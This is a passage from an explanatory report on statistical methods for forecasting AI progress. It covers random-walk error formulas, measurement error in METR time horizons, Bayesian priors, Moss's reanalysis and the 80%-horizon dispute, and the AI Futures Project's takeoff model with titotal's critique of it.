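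The errors grew with distance in about the way the formula predicts, but the average squared error was roughly twice as large as it should have been. The likely reason is that shocks are not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to come just before or after another one. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with one more parameter, θ:

y_t − y_(t−1) = g + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

Here v_t is a new independent shock, and a share θ of it carries over into the next year's change. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones over all 20 years. The pooled errors also fit the predicted Student distribution, with differences no larger than chance would produce.

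Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the size of the errors, so this was not an independent test of the size. It is still good evidence for the formula, since one number had to fit 20 different distances. However, direct estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, a value the tests rejected. Farmer and Lafond thought θ probably differs between technologies, but their series were too short to show this.

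For long-range forecasts, the correction multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 when θ is 0.63. If AI progress had the same θ, the one-year forecast in the example would widen from ±4.6 to about ±5.9 doublings.

Forecast errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts when the researchers lengthened the record from 4 changes to 16. If growth rates had shifted often, the older data would have hurt accuracy more. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

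Farmer and Lafond also used the method to forecast the price of solar panels. The price had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with a volatility of 15%. They forecast that it would keep falling at that rate, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Replacing time with experience

A forecaster might expect to do better by using the cause of progress instead of the date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this with Wright's law, which holds that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. They wrote it as a random walk in which the yearly change in cost depends on the growth of experience:

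y_t − y_(t−1) = ω(x_t − x_(t−1)) + η_t

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is the effect of experience on cost and η_t is a random shock. If X is the yearly growth in x, the variance of the forecast error is

σ²(τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²))

When experience grows at a constant rate, the fraction becomes τ²/m and the formula is the same as before.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the backtest on 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave the experience model the actual future production, which a real forecaster would not have known, but it did only slightly better than the model that used dates alone. The two models usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Production had grown so smoothly that experience was almost interchangeable with time. The paper's error formula also shows that a driver of progress improves a forecast most when it has varied a lot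 in the past, because forecasters need that variation to estimate its effect precisely.

A model based on what drives progress, such as computing power, becomes more useful when the driver's growth is about to change. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in computing power, and both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, their model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability 7 years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. A random walk with a constant growth rate leaves out this kind of slowdown because its range covers only chance variation around steady growth.

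### Records cannot fall

The bell curve describes record scores poorly because it allows for declines, and the best score to date cannot fall unless the evaluator revises it. With an average change of 1 doubling and a standard deviation of 0.8, the curve implies an 11% chance that capability falls in any given quarter, and the one-year range of −0.6 to 8.6 doublings also includes declines.

A forecaster can replace the bell curve with a distribution that starts at zero, such as the gamma distribution. If growth is known to be 1 doubling a quarter and volatility to be 0.8, a bell curve gives a one-year range of 0.9 to 7.1 doublings, while a gamma distribution gives a similarly wide but higher range of 1.5 to 7.7. The choice matters less in longer forecasts, where a decline is unlikely even under a bell curve.

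### Releases are irregular

The cost data had one value a year, but AI companies release models whenever they are ready. The random walk can handle this. If two records are Δ_i years apart, the expected change between them is g·Δ_i and its variance is σ²·Δ_i. The growth rate is still the total change divided by the total time, T, and the estimated volatility becomes

σ̂² = Σ[(d_i − ĝ·Δ_i)² / Δ_i] / (m − 1)

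For a forecast τ years ahead, based on a record spanning T years, the variance of the forecast error is σ²(τ + τ²/T). The error in the estimated growth rate depends on the length of the record but not on the number of models in it.

Dividing by Δ_i makes the volatility estimate sensitive to releases that come close together. At the worked example's pace of 1 doubling a quarter, a gain of half a doubling over a whole quarter adds 0.25 to the sum for σ̂², but the same gain over two weeks adds 0.78. If the two-week gain is really a small measurement error, the estimate still counts it as a burst of progress.

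Converting the records into a regular series creates its own problems. Epoch AI tried several methods in its April 2026 analysis of acceleration. One carried the best score forward each day until a new model beat it, which produces long runs of no change followed by jumps. Another drew a straight line between successive records, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Interpolation suits a comparison of trends, but it spreads each jump over the preceding weeks, which makes progress look smoother than it was and makes neighboring changes alike. Farmer and Lafond warn of a similar effect in their own data, where yearly averaging can create a correlation between independent shocks.

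### Separating measurement error from real change

The simple random walk treats every change in a score as a change in ability. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated METR's horizons, point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate made without using release dates. The series therefore includes each model's estimation error, with no trend to smooth it out.

A more realistic model has one equation for the measured score, z_t, and another for the true ability, y_t:

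z_t = y_t + u_t

y_t = y_(t−1) + g + n_t

Here u_t is the measurement error, with standard deviation r. Commandeur and Koopman, in *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis*, call these the observation equation and the state equation. The model here adds the drift g to their basic version, the random walk plus noise.

Subtracting one measured score from the next gives

z_t − z_(t−1) = g + n_t + u_t − u_(t−1)

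Overestimating capability at one point makes the measured change up to that point too large and the next one too small. Measurement error with standard deviation r therefore gives neighboring changes a covariance of −r² and raises the variance of each change from σ² to σ² + 2r², where σ is the volatility of true progress. A forecaster can estimate σ and r from the observed variance and covariance.

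In the worked example, the correlation between neighboring changes is −0.26 and their variance is 0.64. This implies a measurement error of about 0.41 doublings and a true volatility of 0.56 doublings a quarter instead of 0.8. The one-year range narrows from ±4.6 to about ±3.6 doublings, with the same multiplier of 2.36.

But a correlation calculated from eight changes has a standard error of about 0.35. The true correlation could be zero, meaning a pure random walk with no measurement error, or −0.5, meaning that σ is zero, all the variation is measurement error, and the model becomes the fixed line again. Eight quarters of data are not enough to distinguish these cases. The positive correlation that Farmer and Lafond found in the cost data makes this harder, because it could hide the negative correlation that measurement error creates.

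The evaluator's own error bars also give an estimate of r. If METR's typical error of a factor of two either way is a 95% range, r is about 0.5 doublings, which would leave a true volatility of about 0.37 doublings a quarter in the worked example. This probably attributes too much of the observed volatility to measurement error. Models take the same tasks, so part of the error is common to all of them and cancels when a forecaster subtracts one score from another. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals do not show how much of the error is shared.

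The scale can also change partway through a series. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a 2026 audit of progress records, found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale and that testing procedures changed over time. A random walk model would treat a jump caused by such a change as permanent progress. Time horizons have a related problem between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. Volatility estimated from the years when models were in that range may therefore be too high for forecasting longer horizons.

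### Whether AI resembles the 53 technologies

The backtests support the error formula for costs measured yearly over decades. Forecasters want to use it for AI capabilities measured every few months over a few years, but the sample gives only limited support for that. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available, and kept only those that had improved. Lafond and colleagues warn of strong sample bias, since their data came from published studies of experience curves and many of the series were chemicals from a single 1972 book.

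AI is also improving faster than anything in the sample. METR's growth rate since 2023 is 1.94 a year in natural logs, and the fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, had a rate of 0.84. Faster technologies were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line is

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

At METR's rate, this would give a volatility of about 1.5 a year, or 2.2 doublings. A forecaster with too few AI models to estimate the volatility could use this figure as a rough guide, but getting it means extending the line to more than twice the highest rate in the data. A factor of two in a time horizon may also not be comparable to a factor of two in a cost.

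Farmer and Lafond's series included sudden changes in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts unreliable. AI has had at least one such change. On three of the four measures that Epoch AI studied, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then growth two to three times as fast. Some random-walk models let AI speed up its own progress, so that g rises with y, but the cost data provide little evidence about that possibility.

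Waiting for a longer record narrows the range for growth slowly, and the growth rate may change in the meantime. A cautious planner can prepare for the worst case in the range. Another option is to add information from outside the series, as Merton did for stocks. He required the market's expected return to be higher than the risk-free interest rate, since investors would otherwise have no reason to bear the risk. This ruled out part of the range before he looked at any returns.

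## Bayesian models and the weight of prior beliefs

Merton's requirement that stocks return more than the risk-free rate is a simple example of a prior. Bayesian statistics turns this into a general procedure. The analyst writes the prior as a probability distribution and applies Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the unknown had a particular value. A growth rate becomes more probable if it would have made the observed scores likely, and less probable otherwise.

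Forecasters can use this rule to estimate task difficulty, the abilities of AI models and the trend together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and the trend afterwards. Uncertainty about how hard a task is then widens the range for an AI model's ability, which widens the range for the growth rate and for any date that depends on it.

When measurements are sparse, a joint model can also use each AI model's results to inform the estimates for the others. METR fits a separate slope to each AI model's success curve. In March 2026, it tested pulling these slopes toward their average. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as the pull got stronger, and were best when every model had the same slope. A Bayesian model can do this pulling automatically by treating the slopes as draws from a shared distribution and estimating that distribution's width from the data.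 The slope for an AI model with few informative results then ends up close to the average.

Bayesians also argue that their method is more open, because critics can read the prior and rerun the calculation with a different one.

### What a prior is worth in years of data

The eight invented quarters in the random-walk example gave a growth rate of 4 doublings a year, with a standard error of 1.13. Suppose the forecaster knows the volatility, 1.6 doublings a year, so that growth is the only unknown. Suppose also that METR's 2025 trend led the forecaster to expect about 1.7 doublings a year, a doubling time of seven months. If the prior and the estimation error both follow bell curves, so does the posterior, and its mean is a weighted average:

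posterior mean = w × 4 + (1 − w) × 1.7

w = p² / (p² + 1.13²)

Here p is the standard deviation of the prior and w is the weight on the data. The posterior's standard deviation is 1.13 × √w.

| Standard deviation of prior | Weight on data | Posterior growth, doublings a year | Doubling time | 95% credible interval for doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 3.2 to 10 months |
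| 1.5 | 64% | 3.2 | 3.8 months | 2.4 to 8.6 months |
| 3 | 88% | 3.7 | 3.2 months | 2.1 to 7.3 months |
| No prior information | 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 months | 1.9 to 6.7 months |

The same eight quarters of data therefore give a doubling time of 4.8 months if the forecaster started with a firm belief in a seven-month doubling time, or 3.2 months if that belief was weaker. At those rates, reaching a target eight doublings away takes 3.2 or 2.2 years.

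The strength of a prior can be expressed as the number of years of data that would carry the same weight. With a volatility of 1.6, a record of T years gives a standard error of 1.6/√T, which equals the prior's standard deviation, p, when T is (1.6/p)². A prior with a standard deviation of 0.8 carries as much weight as four years of data, twice the length of the actual record. One with a standard deviation of 3 carries as much weight as about three and a half months of data.

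A forecaster can check whether a prior is too confident by calculating how probable the data are under it. With a prior standard deviation of 0.8, the chance of measuring a rate of 4 or more was about 5%, compared with 24% for a standard deviation of 3. A result that unlikely is a reason to reconsider the prior, although it could also be due to chance.

A uniform prior isn't neutral, because its effect depends on whether it is uniform over growth rates or over doubling times. Suppose growth is between 1 and 4 doublings a year, which is the same as a doubling time of 3 to 12 months. If every growth rate in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the doubling time is under 4.8 months, compared with 20% if every doubling time is equally likely.

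Real forecasters don't know the volatility either, so they need a prior for that too. The eight quarters of data are consistent with a volatility anywhere from 0.53 to 1.63 doublings a quarter. With the tighter prior on growth, the low end of that range gives a posterior of 2.9 doublings a year and the high end gives 2.0, because noisier progress makes the data less informative. Forecasters also have to avoid counting evidence twice. METR's seven-month figure came from models released up to early 2025, so a forecaster who uses it as a prior should leave those models out of the data.

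### One model for tasks, AIs and the trend

In February 2026, Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's revised data with a single Bayesian model. He objected that METR treated all tasks of the same length as equally hard and tried only one shape for the trend. He used the item response formula behind the ECI, but gave each task its own difficulty, b, and slope, and each AI an ability, θ. To put these on a meaningful scale, he tied difficulty to human time:

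b = c + k·ln(human time) + u

The random part, u, allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A ten-minute task that is unusually hard for AI might be as hard as a typical 50-minute one. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor was more than 20.

Other work supports the random part. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if success depended only on a task's length and the AI's ability, an AI's repeated attempts at one task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happened 83% of the time, so some tasks are consistently easy or hard for a given AI for reasons other than length. The evidence for a straight-line link between difficulty and the log of human time is mixed. *BRIDGE* (2026), which applied the same kind of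 model to several benchmarks, also found a straight line, with a doubling time of about six months, but Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

Moss then made ability depend on the release date:

θ = f(release date) + v

The random part, v, lets models released on the same day differ. He tried four shapes for f and left the rest of the model unchanged. The dates below are posterior means for a 50% horizon, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The 125-year horizon is a threshold for an AI that automates coding, taken from the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

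| Shape of ability over time | Doubling time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Shrinks | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Can shrink or lengthen | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Lengthens toward a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

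Moss seems to have counted a month as about 720 hours, all the hours in a calendar month, while METR counts 167 working hours. On the linear trend, the time horizon would reach 167 hours about nine months before it reached 720.

The linear trend had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Both are close to METR's own figures for models since 2023. Kinniment and colleagues later estimated 3.6 months, just outside Moss's interval. That interval is narrow partly because his model, like METR's fixed line, assumes that each AI deviates from the trend independently of its predecessors. It therefore leaves out the lasting shocks that widen a random walk's range. A Bayesian model can account for these shocks and every other source of uncertainty, but only if the modeller includes them.

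### Why the data left the shape open

Moss compared the four shapes with a leave-one-out score, which measures how much probability a model gives to results left out when fitting it. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, was 0.067 for all four. He concluded that METR's data could not distinguish steady growth from accelerating growth.

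These scores are a weak test of the trend's shape. If Moss left out one result at a time, as is usual, the AI's results on other tasks would still determine its ability quite precisely, whatever trend was assumed across release dates. A stronger test would leave out whole models, especially the newest ones, and predict their results from the rest.

When several trend shapes fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the prior. Moss wrote of the choice between a linear and a quadratic trend, "Your priors rule here." Switching from linear to quadratic brings the date of the 125-year horizon forward by two years and seven months, which is more than the full width of the linear trend's interval. If a forecaster averages the two, every 10 percentage points of probability moved from linear to quadratic brings the mean date forward by about three months.

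He also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, a date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior. In a simple version of this curve, the growth rate is a constant divided by the time left until the singularity. Suppose growth today is 2.8 doublings a year, which matches Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. If the singularity is 10 years away, the curve over the past two years falls below a straight line by at most about 0.12 doublings, or 8% of the horizon. If it is 40 years away, the gap is about 0.03 doublings. Measurement error for a single model is often a whole doubling, so both dates fit the data about equally well. The likelihood is therefore nearly flat across singularity dates, which leaves the posterior close to the prior.

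The data were more informative about whether growth was slowing. In the power-law model, which allows growth to slow down or speed up, the posterior favoured acceleration and gave no support to growth slower than exponential. This result depends on the period covered. Moss's main fit used only METR's revised data, and when he added the older AI models, the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

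AI coding assistants chose the priors, which Moss considered reasonable, but he did not test how sensitive his results were to them. He expected the priors to matter little because he had so much data. That is plausible for the estimates of task difficulty, which are based on thousands of attempts by the AIs. But the growth rate and the shape of the curve depend on fewer than twenty release dates, so the priors could matter much more there.

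### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. He distinguished two meanings of "80% success". The typical horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task picked at random.

Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of success on an average one-hour task, 97% on an easier one and 35% on a harder one. Its chance on a task picked at random from the three is only 71%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. Its marginal 80% horizon is therefore shorter than its typical 80% horizon, which is an hour. If the chances are instead 50%, 88% and 12%, the two effects cancel and the average is 50%, so the typical and marginal 50% horizons are the same.

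Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had published an estimate of about 15 minutes. He argued that METR was reporting something close to the typical horizon, while users need the marginal one.

A METR researcher replied that METR's method was closer to marginal. METR fits its logistic curve to every attempt, on easy and hard tasks alike, without calculating an average difficulty for each task length. Alexander Barry, a statistician who had worked with METR, added that the curve's shape already reflects the spread in difficulty, because unusually easy long tasks and unusually hard short ones flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. For one of the newest models, the METR researcher compared METR's own horizon of 42 minutes with a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of about 5 minutes in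 Moss's analysis.

Moss conceded that he had been wrong to describe METR's figure as typical. He still doubted that it was marginal, because calculating a marginal horizon means averaging over the spread in difficulty, and METR does not do this explicitly. His reply weakened his original criticism, since METR's figure was already much lower than the typical horizon he had accused it of reporting. But it did not explain why his marginal horizon was so much shorter than METR's figure.

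Barry built his own Bayesian model and agreed with Moss that the marginal definition was the right one. His 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were several times shorter. Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks that no human had been timed on, for which METR uses estimated lengths. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had measured human times. Barry had heard that, for a group of tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

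Moss's single spread term included errors in estimated task times. If someone estimates a 30-minute task at two hours, it looks like an unusually easy two-hour task, so the model overestimates how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A larger spread shortens the marginal horizon. Barry estimated the spread separately for tasks with measured times and used only those to calculate horizons.

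Later work gives little support to a tenfold overstatement. In Barry's March 2026 note for METR, reasonable alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to a factor of two. Nguyen and Fithian's main model averages explicitly over the spread in difficulty, as Moss recommended, and it predicted unseen results better than a METR-style curve at both 50% and 80%. The exact figure remains uncertain, and Moss thought that estimates of 80% horizons still depended heavily on the prior.

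Even a large error in the 80% horizon would shift forecasts by a limited amount. On Moss's linear trend, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 and the marginal one in October 2030. At 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon grows by a factor of about 25 in those 20 months, which is roughly the ratio between Moss's two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between the dates is also 20 months for the 125-year horizon. On the quadratic trend, it is only 10 or 11 months because the doublings come faster.

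The same problem is harder at higher success rates. METR estimated in January 2026 that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair.

### Human times as unknowns

Moss acknowledged that his intervals were too narrow because he treated human completion times as exact. METR's public summary gives only an average for each task, and both METR and Moss treated that average as the task's true length. In a note, Barry estimated that 80% of human attempts were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four.

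A Bayesian model can treat the true length as another unknown:

ln(measured time) = ln(true time) + error

The model then estimates the true times along with the abilities and difficulties. An error in a task's length widens the ranges for everything that depends on it, and the model no longer has to treat the error as unusual difficulty. Moss expected this to narrow the gap between typical and marginal horizons.

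Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, built this missing part from METR's records of individual attempts. He compared three distributions for the error in human times, using the same kind of leave-one-out score:

| Distribution | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Student's t | −1097.5 |
| Log-normal | −1164.9 |
| Weibull, which Moss had suggested | −1219.3 |

These gaps of 67 and 122 points are far larger than the 6 points between Moss's trend shapes. METR has many human attempts, so its data can constrain the variation in human times much more firmly than the shape of the AI progress trend. After reading Barry's comment on how inaccurate the estimated lengths were, Korenblit also widened the prior for their errors from 0.8 to 1.25 in log-minutes. The results changed little.

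Korenblit then fitted the kinked trend that Moss had skipped because of the computing time. The best place for the bend was early 2024. Weighting the kinked and straight trends by how well they predicted gave the kinked trend 64% of the weight. The two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result a lean, not a clear win.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis barely changed the doubling time but widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. The assumption that Moss worried about therefore seems to matter much more for the horizons than for the growth rate.

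Barry's March note for METR listed a fully Bayesian model among the changes that were too large to include. At the end of November, METR's list of research notes had no later note on such a model. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the ECI in November, and Barry described the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026). The ECI scores individual models, so a forecaster who wants a growth rate still has to choose a trend to fit through the scores and a prior for that trend.

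### Whether the prior decides the answer

Sceptics can object that with a dozen or so models, a Bayesian forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's own opinion. The worked example supports this objection, since a confident prior supplied two-thirds of the answer. Moss's singularity date supports it more strongly, because the data added almost nothing.

Bayesians reply that other methods make the same choices without writing them down. A forecaster who fits a straight line gives every other shape zero probability, and one who starts the line in 2023 gives the models from 2019 to 2022 no weight. Moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 more than halved METR's doubling time, a larger change than the difference between 4.8 and 3.2 months in the example.

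Until March 2026, METR's software contained an accidental prior, a penalty that grew with the square of each AI's slope. Mathematically, this is the same as a bell-curve prior centred on a slope of zero, which would mean that longer tasks are no harder than short ones. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had affected METR's published horizons for a year.

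This reply shows that every method needs assumptions, but not that any particular prior is right. A standard line fit also has the advantage that two people who use the same models and starting date get the same answer, whereas a forecaster can adjust a prior until the result looks right. Being open about priors helps only if someone checks them. Moss published his code, but a reader would have to search it for the priors, and he didn't report results under different ones.

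Forecasters can show how much the prior matters by publishing results for several priors. If the results are close, the data have largely settled the question. If they range from 2.5 to 3.7 doublings a year, readers should see that range, which a single posterior would hide. More data would narrow the gap only slowly. If the example's record were extended from two years to four and growth continued at the same pace, the tight prior would give 2.9 doublings a year and the wide one 3.8.

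## Models of what drives growth, with parameters set by judgement

Some forecasters doubt that the past growth rate is the right thing to estimate, because they expect the causes of growth to change. Companies may run short of chips, electricity, money or staff, which would slow the growth of computing power and, with it, AI progress. AI may also take over more of the research that produces better AI, which would speed progress up. Causal models are meant to include both effects, which a line fitted to past scores leaves out.

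The best-known example comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. The group published a new model at the end of December 2025. It has many more parameters than a trend line, and far more than data on a dozen or two AI models can determine. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group wrote that only some of the values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

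### From computing power to research and back

The model measures AI progress by effective compute, E. This is the amount of computing power that developers would need to train an equally capable AI with today's methods. It is a product:

E = C · S

C is the computing power actually used for training, and S is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from each unit of it. The forecasters project C and the size of the research staff into the future. Software efficiency grows through research:

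dS/dt = S^(1−β) · R

R is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β, so growth slows as software improves unless research effort keeps rising. If AI doubled research effort once, software would improve twice as fast at first, but the growth rate would gradually return to its old level. Software would end up 2^(1/β) times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

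Research effort depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its research taste, or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Running experiments takes coding labour and computing power, and a shortage of either limits the benefit of more of the other. As effective compute rises, AI does a larger share of the coding and then replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. That raises research effort, which raises effective compute further.

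The forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs before it can automate coding. They convert METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute, then extend it until the horizon is long enough, a length they have to guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, chose 3 years of human work at 80% success. His co-author Eli Lifland chose about 125 years.

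The model then gives dates for several milestones, including:

- Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: AI also matches the best human researchers' taste, which makes human researchers obsolete.
- Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
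- Superintelligence: AI is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two.

### How guesses become a range of dates

Each author gives every uncertain parameter a probability distribution. A computer draws one value from each distribution, solves the equations forward in time and records when each milestone arrives. It repeats this many times, and the spread of dates gives the forecast. This procedure is called Monte Carlo simulation. Some draws are correlated, so in runs where AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste.

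Some of the parameters have very wide distributions. For example, the 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up a company's research runs from 2 to 201 times.

With Lifland's parameters, the median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085, compared with the model's 90th percentile of 2062. Kokotajlo's parameters gave 2029, and he moved his forecast to 2030. He intuitively expected AI to automate coding within five years, but he thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

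The simulations also estimate the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, which depends heavily on research taste. Suppose each doubling of effective compute produces m doublings of taste. With fixed computing power and no further gains in coding, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress then speeds up by itself if m is greater than β and slows down if m is smaller. Progress sped up by itself in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters.

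### The doubling difficulty parameter

The forecasts for coding depend most on a parameter called d, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If the next doubling takes τ units of effective compute (counted in factors of ten), the following one takes dτ, and the one after that d²τ. Growth is exponential when d is 1, superexponential when it is below 1, and slower than exponential when it is above 1. The compute needed for n doublings is

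τ(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = τ(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

If d is below 1, this sum never exceeds τ/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The paper's median for d was 0.92, which puts that level at 12.5 times the compute needed for the next doubling.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects the dates. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, effective compute grows at a steady rate, and the horizon's next doubling takes 5.5 months, the authors' median estimate in December 2025. The table gives the time until the horizon reaches each author's threshold, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours.

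| d | 3 years of work (Kokotajlo) | 125 years of work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.92 | 3.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 5.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 1.05 | 7.7 years | 12.8 years |

The choice of threshold changes the answer by about three months when d is 0.85, and by more than two years when d is 1.

The effect is larger in the full model, where later milestones depend on the earlier ones. With the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a more aggressive set of parameters, built to match the 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034. Kokotajlo found that a d of 1 delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but only to 2030 if the horizon also kept doubling every four months, as it had recently.

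Lifland defended a value below 1 with two arguments in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The first is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because a task's length is the time it takes a human. If a finite amount of compute is enough to build such an AI, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers made the same argument in their 2025 paper.

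His second argument is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Going from 1-minute to 2-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which AI has to learn piece by piece. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills are much the same from one long task to the next, so AI that learns them should improve on many long tasks at once.

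Neither argument gives a number. To get one, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be, then checked which d his answers implied. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied a d of 0.93. Comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied 0.7. He chose a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted past data poorly, and wrote that his intuitions were not strong evidence.

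The infinite-horizon argument is weak for tasks that take a long time because they have many steps, rather than because they are difficult. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of work, measured by how long the work would take a human. Its success rate falls to 80% on tasks of about 22 hours, and halving the error rate only doubles that horizon. If developers halved the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon would grow exponentially but never become infinite.

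Lifland replies that a much faster AI could make many attempts in the time a human needs for one. With a 2% chance of success on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. That helps only if the AI can tell which attempt worked. So the key question is whether AI learns to catch its own mistakes on long tasks, and past horizons provide little evidence about that. Moss refit METR's data and could not distinguish steady from accelerating growth, and Lifland agreed that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for d.

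### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The model behind *AI 2027* was simpler. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of it after working through the code. Much of the critique was about the superexponential curve, which had 45% of the probability. The curve started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling took 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9).

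titotal derived the curve's equation and showed that the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon. An AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would get there on the same day. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. By that rule, a horizon ten doublings shorter goes with a first doubling time of about 13 months instead of 4.5. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends heavily on the 10% figure, and the original model treated that figure as certain.

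titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The superexponential curve missed METR's earlier horizons. The model also implied that AI research was running about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The authors traced much of this to a bug in the code that calculated the research speed-up. Once they fixed it, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better and the exponential curve matched them worse. They admitted that the better match was luck, since they had not run this check before publishing.

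Another objection, which the forecasters accepted, was that the data allow many other curves. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's horizons, and they fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had a horizon of a few months then.

titotal found a further problem in the group's preferred method, which began with the date when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The authors had fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation did not use it. It drew the date from ranges that the forecasters had supplied. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges.

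The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Those corrections, along with others from the critic Peter Johnson and a few from the authors themselves, moved Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" (a stronger version of the Automated Coder) from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

With the parameters at their medians and superexponential growth, the December 2025 model moved the date again, from the old model's January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming a smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding, partly because the old model had left out the fact that ideas get harder to find. Revised parameters, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year. The group wrote that these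 modelling changes had moved its views more than new evidence had. The ranges in the April 2025 forecast covered uncertainty about the parameters, but most of the error was in the equations and the code.

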